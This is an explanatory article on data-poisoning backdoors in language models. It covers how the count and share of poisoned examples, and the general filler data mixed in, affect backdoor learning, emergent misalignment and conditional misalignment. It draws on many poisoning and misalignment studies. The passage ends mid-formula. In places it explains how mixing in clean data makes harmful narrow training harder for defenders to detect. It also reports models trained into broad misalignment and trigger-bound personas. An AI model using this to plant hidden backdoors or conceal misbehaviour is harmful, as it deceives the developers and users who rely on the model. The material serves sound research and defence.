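# Mixing backdoor examples into general instruction data: how the number and share of poisoned examples shape what a language model learns

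## Backdoors, instruction data and how a mixture is described

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses this targeted behaviour beforehand. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which some training examples pair the trigger with the targeted behaviour and the model learns the association along with everything else in its training data. Most of that data is often ordinary material, such as tens of thousands of requests for summaries, recipes or bits of code with sensible answers. The number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data both affect what the model learns.

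A model with a harmless backdoor might answer English questions in English but switch to German whenever a question contains a certain code word. The code word is the trigger and the German answer is the targeted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built such a backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They favour language switching as a test behaviour because anyone can check objectively whether it happened, and because greater capability alone does not raise a model's score.

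### Supervised fine-tuning and Alpaca

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. The developer collects pairs of instructions and desired answers, and training adjusts the model's weights so that each answer becomes more probable given its instruction. For one pair with an answer of T tokens, training reduces the loss

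loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(answer token t | instruction, earlier answer tokens).

This formula applies equally to good and bad answers, so the same step that teaches a model to draft an email will also teach it to answer in German after a code word. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, training on human feedback and the examples in a prompt as places other than fine-tuning where poisoned data can get in.

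The best-known instruction set in this literature is Alpaca. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instruction-answer pairs written by people and used them as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated about 52,000 more at a cost of less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the data in three hours using eight graphics processors. The name Alpaca now covers both the dataset and the fine-tuned model. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, the model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The model's faults include short answers and confident errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

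Taori and colleagues released the Alpaca data so that academics could run controlled comparisons on common material, and poisoning experiments need much the same thing. The set is public, has a known size, covers many kinds of request, and takes little compute to retrain on. A model trained on the untouched version also serves as a control. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned Alpaca and ran its official training script in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, drew instructions from Alpaca for two of its tasks, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) still uses the full set as its base. However, Alpaca holds short, single-turn exchanges in the style of a model from before 2023, so results on it may not carry over to the long tool-using conversations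 on which developers now train agents.

### Poison count, clean count and poison share

Three quantities describe a mixture. The poison count N is the number of poisoned examples, the clean count B is the number of all the others, and the poison share is

p = N / (N + B).

If 52 examples in a set of 52,000 teach the German answer, then N = 52, B = 51,948 and p = 0.1%. Yan and colleagues used this count in one experiment and 520 examples, or 1%, in their main ones. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* poisons 20% of the same set, or 10,400 examples.

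The poisoned share of a dataset depends on whether the poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to them. Yan and colleagues replaced clean examples, so the total stayed fixed. The choice hardly matters with 52 poisoned examples, but 10,400 would make up 20% of Alpaca if they replaced clean examples and 16.7% if they were added to the full dataset.

Count and share can move independently, as the German example shows at different sizes of training set.

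| Total examples | Share p if N stays at 52 | Count N if p stays at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.52% | 10 |
| 52,000 | 0.1% | 52 |
| 100,000 | 0.052% | 100 |

Raising the share of poisoned examples while keeping the total fixed also raises their count, so an experimenter cannot tell which one caused the effect. Souly and colleagues observe that earlier fine-tuning studies often reported only the ratio. Varying N and B separately makes it possible to distinguish the effects of count and share. Souly and colleagues did this with sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did it across 161 training runs in *SilentCall*, a study of backdoors in tool-using agents. In both studies, the count predicted learning far better than the share.

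That result is less obvious than it may sound, because the share appears directly in the quantity that training minimises. If every example weighs the same, the average loss over the mixture is

average loss = (1 − p) × loss on clean examples + p × loss on poisoned examples.

At p = 0.1%, the poisoned term has a thousandth of the weight. From this formula alone, one would expect a larger clean set to overwhelm the effect of the poisoned examples.

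Reported poisoning rates can't always be compared directly because the denominator varies. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) gives a rate of 5% for 181 examples, but this is 5% of the positive film reviews only. If there were as many negative reviews as positive ones, the rate would be 2.5% of the training set.

The poisoned share also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens, because examples differ in length. Suppose that the clean answers in the German mixture average 100 tokens and the poisoned ones 400. The 52 poisoned answers then contribute 20,800 of about 5.2 million answer tokens, or 0.4%, which is four times their share of examples. If the training code averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, the token share is closer to the poison's actual weight in training. In pretraining, where documents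 vary widely in length, researchers usually count in tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in one experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. This was 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, although the number of poisoned documents was the same.

Repeated passes over the training data also increase the model's exposure to poisoned examples without changing their share. Yan and colleagues trained their 7B models for three passes, so 52 poisoned examples meant 156 exposures. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass.

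### General examples and contrast examples

The clean count B includes both contrast examples and general examples, which serve different purposes. Suppose that in a poisoned example, a user asks why the sky is blue and includes the code word, and the answer is in German. In a contrast example, the user asks the same or a very similar question without the code word, and the answer is in English. In a general example, the user asks for a thank-you letter, which gives the model practice in its other skills. The contrast example helps the model learn when not to produce the targeted behaviour, because it differs little from the poisoned example except in the trigger.

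How much the two kinds differ depends on the backdoor behaviour. If the code word makes the model answer in German, every English pair in Alpaca also weakly shows what should happen when the code word is absent, because any question could be answered in German. But ordinary examples, such as writing a thank-you letter, don't teach a model when to refuse, so for a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests, only harmful requests paired with refusals can serve as contrast.

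Studies differ widely in how they combine poisoned, contrast and general examples. In their experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues matched each poisoned example with one contrast example and filled the remainder with general ones, so a set of 1,000 with 100 poisoned examples also has 100 contrast and 800 general examples. In a comparable test, Li and colleagues used 400 poisoned examples, 400 contrast examples and no general data. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,000 conversations and made a clean and a poisoned version of each, so all their clean data are contrast examples. Two papers that report poison shares of 50% and 0.1% may therefore also differ in the type of clean data they use. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) described an early form of contrast example in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. Their "negative samples" are clean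 texts that contain part of the trigger and keep their correct label.

### What a working backdoor must satisfy

A model that answers every question in German gets a perfect score on questions with the code word, but this is an obvious fault rather than a backdoor, because the code word doesn't change its behavior. Four measures together distinguish the cases.

| Measure | Test prompts | Result for a working German backdoor |
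|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Questions with the code word | Nearly all answers in German |
| False-trigger rate | Questions without it | Almost no answers in German |
| Near-miss behaviour | Questions with a similar but wrong word | Answers in English |
| General skill | Ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning | Same scores as after fine-tuning without poison |

A model is a specialist if it shows the behaviour on almost every input, and so fails on the false-trigger rate, or if it has lost its general skill. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that an attack with a high ASR is of little use if it ruins performance on clean inputs, since the owner would notice. Yet *ELBA-Bench* (2025) argues that backdoor benchmarks have concentrated on ASR and neglected other measures.

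ASR is hard to interpret without a base rate. Li and colleagues report it for poisoned and unpoisoned models, with and without the trigger. Before poisoning, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83% of the harmful test requests that contained a trigger. After poisoning, the average over five attacks was 89%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, which refused far more often before poisoning, the same measure rose from 16% to 90%. The final figures are almost equal, but only the Llama result shows that the backdoor had a large effect. The German example doesn't have this problem, because an unpoisoned model rarely answers an English question in German.

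The main difficulty with the false-trigger rate is that papers use inconsistent terms for it. Pallakonda and colleagues call it the false positive rate. One of their agents showed the targeted behaviour on 99.6% of triggered conversations and on 0.3% of untriggered ones. Souly and colleagues report the complement as "clean accuracy", which in their German experiments is the share of untriggered answers that stay in English, whether or not they are correct. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, so a model could score 100% under one definition and poorly under the other.

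Testing with near-miss triggers catches false activations that random clean prompts miss. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier of film reviews with a whole sentence as its trigger. The backdoor did well on the two usual measures, with 93.4% accuracy on clean reviews (against 93.5% for the unpoisoned model) and an ASR of 96%. But three fragments of the sentence, of a kind common in reviews, activated it in 94%, 93% and 40% of cases. Yang and colleagues call the rate of such activations the "false triggered rate", a term that covers only near-miss triggers, not prompts in general.

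Raghuram and colleagues found the opposite with a three-word phrase in FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters. The ASR fell from 99% to 21% when the input contained only one word of the phrase, compared with about 10% without poisoning. It stayed high with synonyms. A sound near-miss test therefore needs inputs close to the trigger in meaning as well as in wording. Both experiments used small models that sort reviews into two classes, so the percentages are weak evidence about large chat models.

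To measure how poison affects general skill, a poisoned model should be compared with one fine-tuned on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The original model got 95% right, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples with no poison 50%. Fine-tuning itself caused the drop, partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models no longer replied with a letter. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. Pallakonda and colleagues likewise trained a control on the clean half of their data, and found that a loss of 6 to 8 points on one tool-use benchmark appeared in the control too.

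### Who sets the poison share

Dilution, which means lowering p by adding clean examples, happens in two ways. In the first, one party builds the whole mixture and so chooses the poison share. The attacker in Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, is a publisher who trains a model and uploads it for others to download. The publisher picks N and B, decides how many of the clean examples are contrast examples, measures the result and retrains if it is disappointing. A safety researcher has the same freedom when making a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known flaw for study or for testing detection methods.

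In the other, poisoned examples land in a set that someone else assembled. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who can slip in a small amount of data, by promoting a poisoned dataset or working as an annotator, but does not control training. Raghuram and colleagues add that one dishonest worker in a crowdsourcing project could supply as much as 1% of the examples. It is uncertain how often this could succeed in practice. Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of tampering with fine-tuning data is less well studied than that of tampering with the public web.

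Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on tampered data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A publisher who uses an ordinary procedure on a poisoned mixture fits neither description neatly. For the poison share, it matters who controls B. An outside contributor does not control it and may not know its size. The developer may also filter or subsample the data, which changes N. Someone who contributes 52 examples therefore cannot tell whether they will make up 5.2% of a small training set or 0.05% of a large one.

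## What general data protects: other skills and other behaviour

A model trained only on poisoned examples may well learn the narrow behaviour they teach, but it may also lose skills, stop answering in the expected format, or start misbehaving on prompts unrelated to the training data. Adding general examples helps to prevent this. The number needed depends on the kind of damage, and surprisingly few seem to be enough to keep the model from losing skills.

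### The weighted loss

In terms of the model's weights θ, the average loss over poisoned and clean examples given earlier is

L(θ) = p × L_targeted(θ) + (1 − p) × L_general(θ).

Each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers L fastest, so the basic step is proportional to

−p × ∇L_targeted(θ) − (1 − p) × ∇L_general(θ).

At p = 1 the second term vanishes. A training step that ruins the model's arithmetic then scores the same as one that leaves it intact, if both lower the targeted loss equally. Such damage is a side effect of using the same weights for many tasks, since a change that helps with one can disturb the others.

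The formula also suggests why a little general data might have a large effect. A large model can fit a few hundred poisoned examples in many ways, some of which do far less damage than others. When two of these solutions have nearly the same targeted loss, the general term determines which one training moves towards, even if its weight is only 1%. A low weight slows this movement but doesn't reverse it. When the two terms conflict, however, the compromise between them depends on p and 1 − p.

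### Forgotten skills

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested how much general data it takes to prevent forgetting. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each on text from one of twelve domains, such as emails, research papers or mathematics problems. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. They also used five sizes of fine-tuning set, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text at the point where the model did best on held-out text from the new domain.

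They found that 1% of pretraining text was enough to prevent most forgetting, with little effect on how well the model learned the new domain. A single formula fitted the results closely:

pretraining loss after fine-tuning = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + kq) × M)^α + E.

Here M is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens available from the new domain, and q the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other symbols are constants with separate values for each domain. More text from the new domain increases forgetting, while a larger model reduces it. The factor 1 + kq multiplies the model's size, so adding pretraining text reduces forgetting in the same way as using a larger model. For research papers k is 544, so 1% of pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times as large.

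Because k differs so much between domains, adding 1% pretraining text shrinks the middle term, which depends on the mixture, more in some domains than in others. The fitted constants give the percentage of that term that remains at each level of pretraining text, which is 100% if the mixture has no pretraining text.

| New domain | 0.1% pretraining text | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 18% | 4% | 1% |
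| Research papers | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |

The 1% rule therefore fits mathematics problems well but overstates the protection for Wikipedia, where about half of the term remains. There was also less forgetting to prevent on Wikipedia, because it resembles the pretraining data. Bethune and colleagues found that models forget most when the new domain is far from their pretraining data.

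The absolute amount of text was also small. In one run at 1%, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text by its best point. Variety still matters, though. When the researchers limited the supply of pretraining text during a long fine-tuning run, the model saw the same passages many times and overfitted to them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose. Repeating a few hundred general examples many times would presumably protect less than showing the model the same total number of different examples.

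A mixture with 1% general data has a poison share of 99%. The backdoor mixtures described earlier mostly have poison shares between 0.1% and 50%, so they contain far more clean data than was needed to prevent forgetting in this result. If the result also held for those mixtures, preventing forgetting couldn't explain why they contain so much. But the result comes from small models that had never learned to follow instructions, and loss on pretraining text is only a rough measure of a skill such as arithmetic.

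### Format changes that look like lost skill

Format drift can look like forgetting. If a model writes out the right answer in a sentence, a scoring program that accepts only a single letter will mark it wrong. General data in the wrong format itself caused some of the apparent damage in Souly and colleagues' clean control model.

The distinction between format and skill is even clearer in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* by Zeng and Mai (2026). They converted three collections of moral judgements into instructions and mixed them in varying proportions with the training data of Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuned model. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, on each mixture. Its average score on ten general tests was 68.5 before training and between 70.8 and 71.2 afterwards, whatever the mixture. Even the model trained only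 on moral-value data scored in this range, so by this measure narrow training alone did no harm.

On a second test, the model had to state how far it agreed with a value and then choose between two actions. The model trained only on moral-value data didn't answer in the required format, but every model trained on some Tulu data did. The untrained base model failed in the same way, so the narrow data had failed to teach the format rather than destroyed an existing ability to follow it. A poisoned model usually starts from a chat model that already has this ability, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about such a model.

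Zeng and Mai found the best result on the second test at 10% moral-value data, but the difference is too small to support a rule. The F1 score, which here measures whether stated values and chosen actions agree, was 0.8485 with no moral-value data, 0.8521 at 10% and 0.8486 at 40%. It was lowest at 70%, at 0.8378. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Zeng and Mai call the experiment preliminary. The score measures consistency rather than good values, so a model that rejects a value and then acts against it counts as consistent.

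The remedy for a drop in a test score depends on whether the model has lost the skill or only the expected answer format. If a more lenient scorer or a few worked examples in the prompt restore the score, the model still has the skill, and training on some general examples in the right format should be enough. If neither helps, the model probably needs training data that exercises the skill itself.

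### Narrow training that spreads to other behaviour

A model can keep its skills and its format while its other behaviour gets worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training produces broad misbehaviour. It differs from the false triggers that can occur in Pallakonda and colleagues' tool-calling agents, because the misaligned model does things that no training example showed.

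Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared these features before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

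A possible explanation is that training shifts the model towards a malicious character, because such a character would also give the bad advice in the training data. The loss does not penalise that solution at p = 1, but it does when general examples are included, because a malicious character would be unlikely to answer an ordinary request helpfully. Wang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice, and found that broad misalignment depended on the incorrect fraction. The toxic persona feature became more active starting at 5% incorrect data, sometimes before the test questions revealed any misalignment.

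Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how much ordinary instruction data it takes to stop harmful behaviour from spreading beyond the trained domain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each set had 5,400 training examples, and they added randomly chosen harmless instructions equal to 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of that number. Another language model judged the trained models' answers to general questions and to new questions from the trained domain. The table gives averages over the four sets.

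| General data added | Poison share p | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 10.1% | 35.6% | 12.1% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 0.4% | 35.3% | 26.4% |

Adding 270 general examples (5%) reduced the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the trained domain by almost 90%, while the harmful behaviour within that domain hardly changed. General data therefore helps anyone who wants to train a narrow behaviour into an otherwise normal model. This is bad for defenders, because the added data made the harmful training harder to notice without undoing it.

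Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent, so a model that gives incoherent answers more often will look less misaligned. This can't account for the main result in the table, because the share of coherent answers fell only from about 82% to 74% between the first and last rows, while misalignment fell by a factor of more than 40.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, needed somewhat more general data. Its average misalignment on general questions was 30% with no added data, 21% with 1%, 5% with 5%, and about 1% with 50%. Its incoherence stayed at about 7–8%, so the smaller model's rise in incoherence may not be typical. All these figures come from single runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

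Mixtures are again hard to compare because papers use different denominators. *In-Training Defenses* gives general data as a percentage of the harmful data, so 50% means one general example for every two harmful ones. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives benign data as a percentage of the total, from 1% to 33%, so its 33% is the same mixture.

### What the ordinary test questions miss

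A model can show no broad misalignment on standard tests but still show it on prompts that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, varied the share of code from 0% to 100%, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the models the same general questions, unrelated to code, both plainly and with an instruction to put the answer into a code-like template.

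| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, code-like template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o looked almost normal on the plain questions when its training mix was 10% general data and 90% insecure code. With the template, reducing the code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o, and Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment at 5%. The general data taught the models how to behave in general conversations, but they still misbehaved when prompts looked like code. In effect, the resemblance to code acted as an unintended backdoor trigger.

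The results also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On some questions, misalignment with the template peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined at higher shares. The researchers trained six models at each of the shares where this mattered most, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. Testing a single mixture on a few questions can therefore be misleading about how the share affects misalignment.

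These findings make the defence experiments less reassuring. Kaczér and colleagues tested general questions and questions from the trained domain, and answers to the general questions improved greatly. Conditional misalignment appears between the two, on general questions that contain some cue from the training data, so a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions can't rule it out.

A second experiment used clean data that closely resembled the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. At harmful shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, the models gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but some of their answers were misaligned when the researchers added a maritime theme to those questions. At 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests about boredom on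 a fishing trip and 4.3% of requests about making quick money in the maritime industry. These rates rose with the harmful share.

The same GPT-4o model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so testing skills alone would not have revealed a problem. Dubiński and colleagues note that models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse on TruthfulQA, so the contrast examples protected this model's general truthfulness as well as its general behaviour.

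A model can also be trained on general data after the harmful data, rather than on both together. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used the same approach with up to 10,000 helpful conversations and again saw near-zero misalignment on plain questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, with the code-like template. They got consistent results when they used Alpaca data instead.

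That remainder is real but small, well below the 22.3% for the mixture with 20% insecure code. The amount of insecure code can't explain the difference, because 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 conversations give an overall share of 37.5%, which is higher than the mixture's. The order of training probably explains much of it, since in a mixture the harmful examples keep appearing until the end.

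A trigger can keep bad behaviour from spreading to prompts without it, even when the training mix contains no general data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen 2.5 14B learned bad medical behaviour tied to a trigger, with different amounts of benign data. With no benign data, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of prompts with the trigger and 0.0% of prompts without it. The rates were 19.2% and 0.5% at the 50% level, and 18.5% and 0.5% at the 100% level, so adding benign data reduced the triggered misbehaviour only slightly. The 100% level presumably means as much benign data as harmful data, since a model trained only on benign examples would hardly respond to the trigger.

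Mixing in general data doesn't always eliminate the misalignment seen on standard tests either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained only on harmful advice with models that also saw unrelated conversations from UltraChat, a public dialogue dataset. Mixing reduced misalignment slightly for some kinds of advice but didn't eliminate it, and the kind of advice affected misalignment far more than mixing did. By contrast, Kaczér and colleagues removed most of the effect with far less added data than harmful data. The choice of general data may account for some of the difference.

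### Pretraining text, instruction data or the model's own answers

Filler, the clean data mixed with the targeted examples, can be pretraining text or instruction data, for example. Pretraining text preserves what the model learned in pretraining, and results from Bethune and colleagues suggest that very little of it is needed. But most of it contains no requests or assistant answers, so we can't expect it to preserve the habits a chat model learned later. Instruction data such as Alpaca trains those habits directly, but it also teaches the style of the people or the other model that wrote its answers.

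A third option is to give ordinary prompts to the original model and train on its own answers. Researchers call this on-policy data. The answers are already probable under the model, so their loss is low from the start and they pull the weights towards staying where they are. Kaczér and colleagues compared this kind of filler with random instruction data, using the same collection of prompts for both. They also tried selected instruction data, which they chose with the help of models that they had deliberately made misaligned. For each candidate example they computed

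score = (average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. A high score means that the aligned model finds the answer natural and the misaligned models don't, so the example should push hardest against the malicious character. Many of the highest scores belonged to refusals, which made the trained model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers removed them. Averaged over the four harmful sets, the results for the 7B model were as follows.

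| Filler | Misaligned, 5% added | Misaligned, 50% added | Incoherent, 5% added | Incoherent, 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random instruction data | 2.2% | 0.4% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| The model's own answers | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Selected instruction data | 1.0% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 13.4% |

The model's own answers limited the spread about as well as random instruction data and did much less harm to coherence. Selection helped with both. On the 32B model at 5%, selection reduced misaligned answers only slightly, to 4.5% from 5.2% with random data. The model's own answers gave a similar 5.1%, but only 1.8% of replies were incoherent, compared with 7.4% for random data. A large chat model's own earlier answers therefore look like the safest default, though the evidence comes from one family of models and single runs.

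Alpaca's answers come from an old OpenAI model, so they differ from what nearly any model that researchers now train on them would write. Some of the change in a poisoned model's style or test scores may therefore come from Alpaca and not from the poisoned examples.

Dubiński and colleagues took user prompts from a public dataset but had GPT-4.1 write the replies, because they expected data close to the fine-tuned model's own output to work better. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 examples matching Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 benign ones, a poison share of 2.9%. The benign prompts came from Alpaca and a set of mathematics problems, and the model itself wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but it adopted the Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned when a prompt used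 the formatting of the 90 examples.

Filler can also include self-reports, which describe how the model itself behaves. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, self-reports reduced misalignment more than ordinary benign instructions or inoculation prompting did. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave during training so that the model associates the bad behaviour with that instruction. The two methods reduced largely different kinds of misalignment, and their benefits may add up. The comparison doesn't account for the additional examples that self-reports require and inoculation doesn't.

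Filler affects what a model learns, whatever its source. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, studied how different kinds of instruction affect each other. They generated eight types of task from one collection of neuroscience papers and trained models on mixtures of 6,000 examples, always leaving out the type they wanted to test. Across 751 runs, results depended far more on which types a mixture contained than on how many. On Qwen3-32B, an equal mixture of the other seven types raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 20% to only 22%. Dropping three of those types, including critiques of research methods, raised it to 34%.

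Training on definitions helped the model answer questions that combine several facts, but adding those questions to a mixture made it worse at definitions. Similarity between two types of data was therefore a poor guide to whether one would help with the other. The experiment tested gains on new tasks, not the protection of old skills. Still, it suggests that two instruction datasets of the same size could protect a model to quite different degrees, and that a test run is the only reliable way to find out which is better.

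### The cost of too much filler

For a fixed number of poisoned examples N and a poison share p, the training set contains N/p examples, so each tenfold reduction in the share requires roughly ten times as much training compute. By comparison, Kaczér and colleagues removed most of the spread by adding 5% more data, which increased training compute by about 5%. They estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates to select that data takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs.

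If the total is fixed instead, every general example replaces a targeted one. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of emails mixed with pretraining text. A little pretraining text improved the model's predictions of new emails by delaying overfitting, but too much made them worse because the model had too little exposure to the emails. The model also needed more training steps to reach its best result as the share of pretraining text rose.

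Filler that contradicts the targeted behaviour is a different matter, because it can weaken the behaviour at any budget. Suppose that the targeted behaviour has no trigger, and that a share r of the answers to one kind of question are in German and the rest in English. Nothing in the questions reveals which language will follow. If the model answers in German with probability s, its average loss on the choice of language is

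−r × log s − (1 − r) × log(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = r. At a share of 0.1%, a model that fits the data perfectly will therefore answer about one question in a thousand in German.

Kaczér and colleagues saw a similar conflict with a defence that uses no general instruction data. It penalises the model for departing from its original answers on the fine-tuning examples, which in effect trains it on the new behaviour and the old one at once. On a task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model stayed at or below 1%. Adding general instruction data didn't interfere, because those examples contained nothing about what the operators meant.

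A trigger also removes the contradiction in the German example. If the answers are in German only when the code word is present, the English answers belong to different inputs, and the model can fit both the German and the English examples. This is one reason why clean examples may not weaken a triggered behaviour.

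## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples decides learning

Most experiments on triggered behaviours contradict the prediction, based on the weighted loss alone, that an attacker would need about ten times as many poisoned examples if the training set had ten times as much clean data. A few experiments seem to support it. If the prediction were correct, developers could protect a training set simply by making it larger. Several of the studies on both sides can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the share.

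### Three ways to vary the mixture

An experimenter can add clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones, replace clean examples with poisoned ones in a dataset of fixed size, or add poisoned examples to a fixed clean dataset.

| Held fixed | What the experimenter changes | What else changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count N | Adds clean examples | p falls and training usually takes longer | Whether dilution weakens the behaviour |
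| Total N + B | Replaces clean examples with poisoned ones | N and p rise together | How much poison a set of that size needs, but not whether count or share matters |
| Clean count B | Adds poisoned examples | N and p rise together, and the total grows | How much poison is needed against that much clean data, but not whether count or share matters |

Suppose the German backdoor fails with 10 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 and works with 100. Either the higher count or the higher share, which rose from 0.1% to 1%, could explain the change. Repeating the experiment with a set of 100,000 examples separates the two explanations. If 100 poisoned examples are still enough, the count decides whether the model learns the backdoor, and if it now takes 1,000, the share does.

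Adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples directly tests the effect of dilution, but it also lengthens training, which could itself change the result. To check this, an experimenter can train on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture takes.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of experiment on one backdoor. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which became the poisoned answers. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on such lists can still learn to answer in German, an effect called subliminal learning. The clean examples were number lists that the ordinary model wrote for prompts without the trigger.

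| Experiment | German answers to questions with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples, clean examples added | 0% with no clean examples, 72% with 100,000 |
| 30,000 examples in total, share varied | 0% when all were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, 0% when all were poisoned |
| 100,000 clean examples, poisoned examples added | Learning began at about 500 poisoned examples |

In this case, diluting the poisoned examples with contrast examples strengthened the backdoor. Among the runs with a fixed total, the backdoor worked best at a share of about 30%, but it worked even better with 5,000 poisoned examples among 105,000, a share of only 4.8%. The longer training doesn't explain this, because a model trained only on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps never answered in German.

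### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They started with 2,000 harmful questions written by another language model and discarded any that Llama already answered, which kept the base rate of harmful answers low.

The researchers used a batch size of 32, so the model updated its weights after every 32 examples, and they ran each setting five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

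They also used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe their results. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N),

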